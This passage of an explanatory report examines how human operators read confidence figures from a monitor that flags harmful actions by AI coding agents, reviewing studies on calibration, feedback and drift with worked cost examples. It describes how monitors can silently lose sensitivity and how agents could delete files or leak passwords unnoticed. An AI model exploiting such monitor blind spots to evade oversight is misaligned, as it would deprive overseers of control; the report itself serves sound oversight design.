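|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number percentage | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Verbal label | Low | Low | Low |
| Count of past cases | 9 of 509 | 9 of 1,008 | 1 of about 9,500 |
| Grid of 100 dots | 2 filled | 1 filled | None filled |
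| Worth reviewing at a 1% threshold? | Yes | No | No |

The word "low" is the least useful because it can describe all three cases, and only one is worth reviewing. The percentage separates them, but rounding puts the middle case exactly on the threshold, so the interface should show a decimal place. LeClerc found that percentages discouraged worthwhile precautions at probabilities of 17% to 31%. Showing "2%" would plausibly discourage operators at least as much, though this is an extrapolation.

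"9 of 509 alarms like this were real" also shows how much evidence there is, which "2%" does not. With so few real alarms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.3%, so the record doesn't quite establish that reviewing such alarms is worthwhile. However, these experiments didn't test whether readers draw the right conclusion from the size of a sample, and LeClerc's results give no reason to expect better decisions from a count than from a percentage. Counts with different totals may also cause denominator neglect. An operator could think "9 of 509" riskier than "3 of 60" because 9 is larger than 3, so using the same total for both ("18 in 1,000" and "50 in 1,000") would be safer. Any such count requires someone to have checked the earlier alarms, and a long-run count will be slow to reflect a change in the monitor.

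In a grid of 100 dots, the decision depends on a single dot. A grid of 1,000 would show the difference better but take up too much space beside every alarm. An animation would be worse, because at the 2.5 frames a second that Kale and colleagues used, an outcome with a 2% chance appears about once every 20 seconds. Someone who watches for 8 seconds has a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. Quantile dotplots may be more useful for quantities with many possible values, such as how many harmful actions the monitor missed in a week, although this too is an extrapolation from research on bus times.

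In both the bus and the road-salting experiments, the simulated outcomes matched the probabilities on the screen. The results therefore concern uncertainty about the outcome, and don't show how people respond when the displayed probability may itself be wrong. None of the four displays would show that a monitor had stopped working, so an interface needs a separate symbol for that.

If the same probability applies to every alarm, the interface could show it once, above the list, with the earlier note about when a review is worthwhile. LeClerc's attempt to explain a threshold suggests that some operators would still not act on it. Telling them that a flagged action is "18 times as likely to be harmful as an average action" might prompt more reviews, as the odds ratio did for extreme cold. But an action with a 0.5% chance of harm would be described as "5 times as likely", which sounds alarming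 even though it falls below the threshold.

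## Whether showing confidence changes decisions

The bus and road-salting experiments gave people the probability of an event. Operators also see probabilities attached to an AI's judgement, and must choose whether to follow that judgement or work out the case themselves. Experiments on this choice usually find that displaying confidence changes which recommendations people follow, but less often find that it improves their decisions. Their results differ partly because they measure different things.

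### Trust, following advice, accuracy and loss

In many studies, participants rate their trust in an AI, for example from 1 to 5. Other studies record how often participants follow its advice. For estimates such as a house price, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who starts at €300,000, sees the AI's estimate of €400,000 and settles on €350,000 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. Expected loss also includes the harm from each kind of error and the effort of checking.

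People's reported confidence can change while their accuracy stays the same. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three stages. Working alone, participants were right 37.0% of the time. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to 49.8%, though they felt no more confident. An explanation of the answer then made them more confident but no more accurate (48.8%). The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done much better by always accepting its answer.

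Following advice more often helps only if the advice is better than what the person would have done otherwise. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, therefore treated accuracy and trust calibration (how well people's trust matches the AI's reliability) as separate outcomes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trusting or simply following advice from the stricter standard of accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

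Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this standard judges decisions by hindsight. If a recommendation has a 90% chance of being right and the person's own answer has an 80% chance, the person should follow the recommendation, but one time in ten the standard will count that choice as trusting too much. The standard can also lead to contradictory diagnoses. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to follow it too rarely, but researchers often find that most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that the person follows it too often.

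Accuracy has a different weakness when harms are rare. In the worked example, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right about 98% of the time and misses every harm that the monitor flagged. Of the four measures, only expected loss would reveal the problem.

### The ideal reader

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing people with a hypothetical reader who understands a display perfectly and always chooses the best action. This benchmark can show, before an experiment begins, the most the display could help.

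Suppose a new display splits the worked example's alarms into two groups. Ten percent of the alarms each have a 15% chance of harm, and the other 90% each have a 0.33% chance. A review still costs 1 and a missed harm costs 100, and we assume for now that a review always finds any harm. The table gives the average cost per alarm under three policies.

| Policy | Reviews | Missed harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
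| Ignore every alarm | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Review every alarm | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Review only the high-risk group | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Without the display, the best policy is to review every alarm, with a loss of 1.00 per alarm. An ideal reader of the display would lower the loss to 0.40. The display can therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.60 per alarm, or about 305 a day for 509 alarms. If operators with the display had a loss of 0.85 per alarm, they would have achieved a quarter of the possible reduction.

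As with graded alarms, a display can't help if every group is above the 1% threshold, because the ideal reader would review everything anyway. An experiment with such a display would find no benefit, and that result wouldn't show how well people read it.

Guo and colleagues also separate two reasons why people fall short of the ideal. For example, an operator might review 40% of the alarms but only half of the high-risk group. The reviews add 0.40 to the operator's loss, the skipped high-risk alarms add 0.75 and the other skipped alarms add 0.18, for a total of 1.33. An ideal reader who had to review 40% of the alarms would include the whole high-risk group and lose 0.60. The operator loses 0.93 more than an ideal reader who could choose how many alarms to review. Reviewing too many alarms accounts for 0.20 of that difference, and reviewing the wrong ones accounts for the other 0.73, which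 Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. Telling the operator to trust the monitor more or less would not reduce discrimination loss.

They applied the method to three published experiments on AI advice. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants and the AI together did better than either alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Participants did follow the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but nearly all of their loss came from accepting its answer on the wrong questions.

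In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reader would have gained almost nothing by also considering their judgement. Every group would have done better by always following the AI. In the third experiment, on whether defendants would be re-arrested, people did better when they stated a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. Like LeClerc's students, they could make a reasonable estimate and still decide poorly. Guo and colleagues' main calculation gives an upper limit on what an ideal reader could achieve, so the room for improvement may be smaller than it appears, but they reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

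### What evaluations leave out

Few studies of uncertainty displays measure the quality of decisions. *In Pursuit of Error*, by Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, reviewed 86 user studies published between 1987 and 2018 and broke them down into 372 comparisons, each with its own measure and goal. Accuracy was the intended benefit in 36% of the comparisons. Only 8.3% asked for a decision, and 3.8% assessed how close people came to the best decision.

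Only 26% of the studies included a display without uncertainty, and 46% only compared uncertainty displays with one another. Such a comparison can identify a best display even if people would have decided just as well from the AI's answer alone. Hullman and colleagues recommend adding a version without uncertainty and a version in text, and giving participants a task in which errors have consequences.

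They also warn about asking people how confident they feel. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, and higher confidence is good only when the answer is right. Only two of the 86 studies took into account whether the answer was right.

Studies of AI advice since then have measured behaviour more often, but mostly with people who have no experience of the task. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies published since 2018 that met their stricter standard for measuring how people follow advice, and 20 of these used novices. Attempts to improve how people followed advice helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

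### People respond to confidence

In a 2009 experiment reported in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then indicated that a target was present and gave its confidence as 75%, 50% or 25%. The images contained a target exactly as often as the stated confidence implied. When the images were clear, participants reported a target 77%, 52% and 34% of the time, respectively.

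Participants' answers followed the aid's confidence closely, but they would have done better by always reporting a target when the aid stated 75% and never when it stated 25%. That would have made them right 75% of the time at both levels. Working back from the published averages, they were right about 70% of the time at each. With poor images, their accuracy fell to roughly 64% when the aid stated 75% and 53% when it stated 25%. When the aid stated 50%, participants who saw poor images were right only about half the time, so they could learn almost nothing from the image themselves. They still kept overriding the aid at the other two levels. Bliss and colleagues had found the same matching with alarms.

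The participants also became more likely to report a target that wasn't there as the aid's confidence rose. With clear images, they made this error in 26% of the images without a target when the aid stated 25% confidence, and in 63% when it stated 75%. Spain and Bliss see this as a drawback of showing confidence and liken it to automation bias. But anyone who uses the figure well will make more of these errors at 75% confidence. An ideal reader would always report a target at that level, and so would be wrong on every image without one, whereas the participants gave the figure too little weight.

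Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested the effect of showing confidence in a more realistic task. They asked 131 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automatic aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For 67 students, the aid also stated whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned in training that "highly" meant 90% accuracy and "somewhat" meant 60%, which matched the aid's actual accuracy exactly. Each student completed half the missions with a basic display and half with a detailed one that showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

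The students used the confidence labels. They accepted 91% of the aid's correct recommendations when it was highly confident and 87% when it was somewhat confident. They rejected 64% of its wrong recommendations when it was highly confident and 74% when it was somewhat confident. They also decided faster and reported less workload when the aid was highly confident. Yet students who saw the labels did no better on any outcome than those who didn't.

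Without confidence labels, the detailed display did raise the share of correct recommendations that students accepted, from 85% to 91%. It did not help them catch the aid's mistakes. They rejected 72% of wrong recommendations with the basic display and 73% with the detailed one.

### When confidence can improve results

A confidence figure can only show people where the AI's answer is more likely to be wrong, so they need some other way to reach a better answer in those cases.

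In the example with two groups of alarms, reviewing a high-risk alarm is worthwhile only if the operator recognises more than about 7% of the harms. An operator below that level would gain nothing from the display, even if they read it perfectly. If the operator recognised 13.6%, the rate Anthropic's testers managed, the display would be worth about 0.10 per alarm instead of 0.60.

The clearest success for displayed confidence comes from an experiment in which people had an unusually easy alternative. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the aid's confidence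 had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated its accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

According to Tatasciore and colleagues, McGuirl and Sarter's aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. Many pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which led them to reject some correct advice. If they were choosing between two responses, rejecting all of it would have been right 75% of the time, even if they knew nothing else about the icing. This experiment probably overstates how much showing confidence can help with a well-designed aid, because a developer who knew that advice between two options was wrong 75% of the time would do better to reverse it than to label it "low confidence".

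The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment could not use that shortcut. The aid's less confident recommendations were still right 60% of the time, so rejecting them all would have been right only 40% of the time. The students had to judge those missions themselves, and they were good at it, having chosen the right vehicle in about 83% of practice missions without the aid. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how often the students and the aid were right.

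| Missions | Aid alone | Students, basic display | Students, detailed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid "highly confident" | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Aid "somewhat confident" | 60% | 81% | 83% |
| All, with confidence shown | 75% | 83% | 87% |
| All, without confidence shown | 75% | 82% | 87% |

This result doesn't fit the simplest form of the explanation. The students did much better than the aid on the doubtful missions, so seeing the aid's confidence should have helped them. It didn't, because they were already judging the missions for themselves. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission and nothing else to do, so a warning that the aid was unsure gave them little reason to act differently.

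The participants' remaining room for improvement was on the missions where the aid was highly confident. With the basic display, they would have scored 90% on these missions by accepting every recommendation, but they overrode some correct ones and scored 86%. Accepting them all would have raised their overall accuracy from 83% to about 85%. With the detailed display, they already matched the aid's 90%, so accepting every recommendation would not have raised their score.

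Showing confidence therefore helps only if it leads people to a better action than they would have taken without it. This is more likely when they can't check everything. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why graded alarms have helped in experiments where participants also had a second task. An operator who gets 509 alarms a day is closer to that situation than a student who handles one mission at a time.

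Cohen and colleagues' other two experiments partly support the explanation, and also show people failing to use the figures. In one, 100 participants, split into five groups of 20, each attempted ten hard visual puzzles. The AI's answers were right on six of the ten. Participants without AI were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the four groups that saw the AI's answer. The group that also saw the AI's probability for each option scored highest, but the four groups did not differ significantly.

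The probabilities contained information that this group didn't use. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the same responses, accepting the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart and otherwise keeping the participant's answer. The rule scored 69.5%, against the participants' 60.5%. The whole gain came from cases where the AI was correct. Participants accepted 76% of those answers, while the rule accepted 95%. When the AI was wrong, the rule did slightly worse than the participants. Cohen and colleagues devised the rule after the experiment, so it may do less well on new puzzles. But the result suggests that an interface could sometimes make better use of a confidence figure by handling the clear cases automatically than by showing the figure on every case.

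People may override good advice because they also consider their own confidence. In the three-stage experiment, each extra point of initial confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. Keeping an answer because you feel confident in it is sensible if confident people are usually right, but these participants were right only 37% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, and their average confidence was 3.66.

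The remaining experiment used LSAT questions, with 80 participants and an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw probabilities scored 47.0%. Both groups would have done better by always following the AI. A third group read an explanation written by a language model and scored 72.5%, higher than the AI alone. This group accepted 89% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 48% of its wrong ones, while the group shown probabilities accepted 55% and corrected 35%.

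Readers can check an argument about a logic question. The same kind of explanation did not help with the visual puzzles, where participants who read one corrected only 16% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest share of any group. This suggests that an oversight interface should show the evidence for an alarm beside its confidence, in a form the operator can test against the record. A persuasive explanation that the operator can't test may make decisions worse.

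### The amount and kind of uncertainty

Designers can also give more detail about an AI's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnostic recommendations with no uncertainty information, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts helped participants understand the AI more accurately and reduced the mental effort of the task. The large amount did not make the AI seem more transparent, and Jaki and colleagues recommend the moderate amount.

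Better understanding and lower effort also statistically accounted for effects on how appropriately participants followed the advice. This part of the evidence is weaker because participants were randomly assigned the information they received, not their level of understanding. Those who understood the AI better may also have been better at diagnosis.

The source of the uncertainty may matter more than the amount of detail. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) designed two experiments in which people estimate house prices with an AI's help. In one, they attributed the AI's uncertainty either to natural variation in prices (aleatoric) or to gaps in its knowledge (epistemic). In the other, they showed both kinds together. Their example of the distinction is an aunt who sells rural homes and gives a wide price range for a luxury flat in the city. Her range may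 be wide because such prices vary a lot or because she doesn't know the city.

If the aunt is unsure because she doesn't know the city, a buyer who does can improve on her estimate. If she is unsure only because prices vary, the buyer has no better estimate and should usually accept hers, with its wide range. A single confidence figure doesn't distinguish between these situations. Holstein and colleagues' experiments examine how closely people follow advice under each kind of uncertainty. A person who followed it less in both situations would be responding to the uncertainty, but this would be likely to improve the estimate only in the first.

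### The average over many studies

The explanation also fits a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They distinguish augmentation, in which a person with an AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone. They found no synergy on average.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and their 370 effect sizes. They report that in the original analysis, neither displaying the AI's confidence nor explaining its answers led to synergy. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. People who are better than the AI overall are more likely to be better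 on the cases it is unsure about.

Synergy is a demanding standard. Participants who saw probabilities with the visual puzzles improved from 24.6% to 60.5%, a large augmentation, but there was practically no synergy because the AI alone scored 60%. Synergy is still the right standard for an organisation deciding whether to add a person to an automatic monitor, since the monitor could work alone.

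Berger and colleagues think the average is too pessimistic because most studies gave people no chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no indication of whether each answer was right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with such feedback. They measured synergy as the difference, in standard deviations, between the performance of the person and AI together and that of the better of the two alone. Their estimate was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference of 0.34 is uncertain (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69).

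Feedback seemed to matter most when people also saw explanations. In those cases, the estimate was 0.30 with feedback (the interval included zero) and −0.31 without it (the interval was entirely below zero). People may need to learn which explanations go with wrong answers before they can use the explanations. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

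Feedback doesn't guarantee that people will learn to use an aid's displayed confidence. In Tatasciore and colleagues' study, students learned after each of 200 missions whether they and the aid had been right, and Spain and Bliss's participants received feedback after every image. Both groups still overrode advice they would have done better to follow. Operators of AI agents will usually have less feedback to learn from, because they may never find out whether an alarm they dismissed was real.

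## When the displayed confidence is itself wrong

Spain and Bliss, like Tatasciore and colleagues, showed people confidence figures that matched the aid's real accuracy. Operators of AI agents can't assume this match, because a monitor's confidence may be wrong from the start or become wrong as conditions change. A wrong figure can lead to worse decisions than no figure, and people rarely notice the error without help.

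### The cost of an uninformative label

Suppose the interface marks 10% of the worked example's alarms "high risk" and operators review only those. If the labels are as good as those in the two-group example, the marked alarms include about 83% of the real harms, and the average cost is 0.40 per alarm. If a fault assigns the labels at random, the marked alarms include only 10% of the harms. Reviews still cost 0.10 per alarm, but missed harms among the unmarked alarms add 0.9 × 1.8% × 100 = 1.62, bringing the total to 1.72. Without any labels, operators would review every alarm at a cost of 1.00 each. The faulty labels therefore cost 0.72 more per alarm than having no labels, or about 366 more a day.

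More generally, if a share q of the real harms carries the mark, the cost per alarm is

0.10 + 1.8 × (1 − q),

which is below 1.00 only if q is more than one half. Labels that put 40% of the harms in the top tenth would be four times better than chance, yet following them would cost 1.18. The loss comes from believing the labels. An ideal reader who knew how poor they were would ignore them and review everything.

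Some errors in the displayed confidence don't matter. In the two-group example, the true probabilities of harm are 15% and 0.33%. If the interface doubled both, they would still fall on opposite sides of the 1% threshold, so the decisions would stay the same. If it quadrupled both, operators would review every alarm, which is no worse than having no labels. But if it divided both by 20, operators would review nothing, at a cost of 1.80 per alarm. At these costs, a monitor that understates the risk can do more damage than one that overstates it.

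### Following labels that carry little information

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI that was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

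Fregosi and colleagues call the AI calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. They call it miscalibrated on seven, where it was either highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. The AI was moderately confident on the remaining five. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

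Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in a much stronger sense than usual. A monitor that is calibrated in the ordinary sense should be wrong about once in every ten times it states 90% confidence, but they would count that error as miscalibrated. Their calibrated labels reveal whether each answer is right, and their miscalibrated labels indicate the opposite every time. Recalibrating an ordinary monitor is unlikely to produce a difference as large as 18 points.

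They also measured two biases. Automation bias is how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice, divided by how often they kept it. It was 0.14 with calibrated labels and 0.46 with miscalibrated ones. Conservatism bias is how often people with a wrong answer didn't adopt the AI's correct one, divided by how often they did. It was 0.54 with calibrated labels and 6.29 with miscalibrated ones, so when the AI was right but only slightly confident, people usually stayed wrong.

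Participants rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that people sensed the mismatch. The bias measures suggest a simpler explanation, that participants followed the labels whether or not they were accurate. When the AI was wrong, miscalibrated labels were always high, and automation bias was 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels correctly indicated whether the AI was right, which is hardly better than chance. However, the calibrated and miscalibrated conditions used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the gap may reflect the puzzles' difficulty.

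### Noticing miscalibration and being told about it

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a milder fault, closer to ordinary miscalibration. In their first experiment, 126 people identified which of three US cities a photo showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos without feedback, only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the fault, while most thought the confidence was appropriate.

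The fault still affected their decisions. On the next 30 photos, the advice raised accuracy by 11.9 points in the well-calibrated group, 7.2 in the overconfident group and 6.5 in the underconfident group. People accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. Neither this experiment nor Fregosi and colleagues' had a group that saw advice without confidence scores, so they don't establish that showing wrong scores is worse than showing none.

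In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice photos whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned after each practice photo whether they had been right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions were no more accurate than those made in the first experiment.

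With the overconfident AI, the warning reduced the rate of accepting wrong advice by about 10 points but raised the rate of rejecting correct advice by about 7. The accuracy gain was 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Participants also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. The warning had made them more sceptical in general, when they needed to reject wrong advice while still accepting correct advice.

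The warning's wording may have contributed. The overconfident AI overstated its accuracy by 10 points, but the warning gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the average stated confidence of 80% would have got 60%, below the 65% that people achieved alone. But this can't explain the underconfident group, whose warning gave them a reason to accept more advice. They did not accept significantly more.

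Hedged language can have a similar effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate.

### Learning from feedback

People can become more selective if they see enough outcomes. In an experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour in a one-second animation of dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each judgement whether they had been right.

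Participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten judgements to 87% in the last ten with an overconfident AI, and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. These final scores were about the same as the 86% reached with undistorted confidence. A fourth group had an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low. Accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members did not exceed 60% over the last 20 judgements.

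Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the equation

log-odds(v) = b + w × log-odds(c),

where c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's belief that it is right. The term b represents general trust, and w represents how strongly the participant responds to differences in confidence. After each outcome, both change in proportion to the participant's surprise. Someone who becomes more sceptical lowers b, while someone who becomes more selective raises w.

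Among participants with the overconfident AI, b fell on average from 0.62 to −1.9, and w rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. These values imply that participants at first believed the AI was probably right whenever it stated more than roughly 25% confidence. By the end they required about 66%, which was still below the best cut-off of about 75%.

Half of the AI's answers in this experiment were wrong, so participants quickly saw many right and wrong answers. But in the worked example, an operator who reviewed 50 alarms would find about one real harm, which is far too few to learn which confidence levels to believe.

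### Recovery after confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when wrong confidence is only temporary. Participants saw a simulated AI's answers to 60 invented questions, judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They learned the result immediately after each bet. For one group, the AI's stated confidence was informative throughout. For another, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong despite stated confidence of at least 70%, but the confidence was informative before and after them.

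The group that saw confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group without faults, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. A third group, which saw five correct answers with low confidence, was affected less. After the faults, it earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for the group without faults.

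Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect on bets. Participants who saw five judged 90% of the last 20 answers correctly, close to the 92% among those who saw none, but bet 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. They had relearned which answers to believe but were less willing to act on that judgement. Their caution cost them money only because the fault had ended and nobody had told them. Operators would be in the same position if someone repaired a monitor without telling them.

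Mistrust also spread to the kind of question that had no confident errors. When the errors affected only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected kind and 0.5 cents on the other. If a monitor is confidently wrong about file deletions, operators may also start to doubt its alarms about leaked passwords, even if those alarms are accurate.

### Showing doubt about a forecast

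When nobody can correct a doubtful figure, a designer can display the doubt beside it. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, tested this way of showing second-order uncertainty in two experiments with 90 people each. Participants decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. The cost and the penalty were the same as in LeClerc's road-salting task, so blankets were again worth sending when the chance of freezing was above 17%.

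In the first experiment, a quantile dotplot of 20 dots showed the possible temperatures, always with the same spread. Participants made 12 decisions from the dots alone, then 36 with an added line of text giving the forecasters' confidence in the forecast as high, medium or low. Based on the dots alone, the best policy was to send blankets whenever the average forecast was below 33.9°F (1.1°C).

Without the text, participants took more risk than the best policy would. They became more cautious as the stated confidence fell, and at low confidence they were more cautious than the best policy. The size of the change varied. Between the decisions without text and the low-confidence ones, about half of the participants moved their cut-off by less than 1°F, while 17 moved it by more than 2°F. Practice may explain part of this change, because the decisions without text always came first. The three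 confidence levels came in random order, so the differences between them are stronger evidence that the stated confidence affected decisions.

The second experiment also varied the spread of the dots. Participants responded more to the spread than to the text, perhaps because the spread was easier to see. Low stated confidence still made participants more cautious on average, but 32% to 41% of them, depending on the spread, became less cautious. Stated confidence affected how trustworthy participants rated the forecasts, but the spread made almost no difference to those ratings.

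Padilla and colleagues recommend stating confidence in a forecast alongside its numerical uncertainty. Their results show that people use such statements, but not whether they use them well, because "low confidence" had no exact meaning. If it meant that the real spread was 3°F instead of 2°F, the best cut-off for sending blankets would rise from 33.9°F to 34.9°F, and participants should have been more cautious. If it meant that the forecast might have no connection to the weather, they should have given more weight to how often it freezes at that time of year. If it freezes on less than 17% of nights, doubt about the forecast was a reason to send blankets less often, so some of the participants who became less cautious may have been reasoning sensibly.

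The same ambiguity would affect a statement of low confidence in a monitor. Suppose there is a probability d that the monitor has failed and its alarms are now unrelated to harm. The probability that a flagged action is harmful is then

(1 − d) × 1.8% + d × 0.1%,

which falls below the 1% threshold once d exceeds about 47%. At that point, reviewing each alarm costs more than it saves, and the operator should have the monitor checked instead. An operator who responded to the doubt by examining every alarm more carefully, as many of Padilla and colleagues' participants might, would be wasting effort.

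### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people misread accurate confidence, a designer could distort it to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people left their answers unchanged about half the time after seeing advice. They built a statistical model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the displayed confidence that should make final answers most accurate. If A is the log-odds of the AI's confidence in its answer, the display shows the confidence whose log-odds are

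αA + β.

With α = 1 and β = 0, the confidence stays as it was. With β = 1, the display never shows less than 73%. The recommended answer doesn't change.

Researchers tested exaggerated confidence figures on four tasks, including dating paintings and detecting sarcasm, with 50 US participants per task. Accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two of the tasks in the UK, people who saw the exaggerated figures did 5.2 points better than those who saw the original ones.

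The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, compared with 64% to 73% for people alone. In that situation, almost anything that makes people follow advice more often will raise their accuracy, even if they also accept more wrong answers. The benefit was largest on the tasks with the most accurate advice. It could disappear or reverse where operators are better than the monitor at judging the doubtful cases.

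Exaggerating confidence may also stop working over time. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual answers and did not study how people adapt, but Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount overconfidence within 50 judgements, and Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants stayed wary long after a few confident errors. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and consider it currently unsuitable for practical use. Fregosi and colleagues add that in high-stakes work it could make people accept more wrong advice. If an operator compares each probability with a review threshold, distorting the probabilities would also make that comparison meaningless.

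Distorting the displayed confidence based on a wrong theory of behaviour could even discourage necessary reviews. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed 325 people a model's predictions about rain or loan repayment. Calibrating the model hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed its predictions. The researchers then adjusted the calibrated figures using prospect theory, which holds that people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Their formula turns 80% into about 94% and 20% into about 13%. With this adjustment, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely, but their reported trust didn't change. The study measured agreement with the model, not the quality of the decisions.

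In the worked example, the same formula would display an alarm's 1.8% chance of harm as about 0.4%, below the threshold for review. LeClerc's students saw accurate percentages and took too few precautions, although prospect theory would predict that operators overreact to the accurate 1.8%.

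## Detecting and showing drift

Drift can make a monitor's error rates and confidence figures wrong without any change on the screen. To detect it, someone has to keep measuring the monitor, and the best measurement depends on what has changed.

### What can change

Suppose the company in the worked example starts using its coding agents on projects in a new programming language. The agents' actions look different, but the same kinds of actions are still harmful. This is covariate shift, which *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?* (2024) defines as a change in the inputs that leaves the relationship between inputs and outcomes intact. The monitor may or may not work well on the new language.

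The base rate can also change. If users give the agents riskier jobs and the share of harmful actions doubles to 0.2%, the predictive value of an alarm rises from 1.8% to about 3.5%, even if the monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same.

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between input and harm. For example, deleting old log files may be harmless until auditors ask the company to keep them. The same command is then harmful, but nothing in the command itself shows this.

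An update to the agent can cause all these changes at once. The new model may write its commands differently, make fewer mistakes and find new ways to cause damage. The update can also disrupt a monitor directly, as happened with Shire and Kim's probes.

### Why the alarm count hides lost sensitivity

The number of alarms is easy to display but is a poor measure of missed harms. If the example monitor's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, it would raise 6 true alarms a day instead of 9. The number of false alarms would not change, so the daily total would fall only from about 509 to 506.

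The daily total typically varies by about 22 through chance alone. Even someone who knew the old daily average exactly would need about seven months of counts to detect a drop of three at two standard errors. By then the monitor would have missed about 630 additional harms. A rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 5.03% would completely offset the drop.

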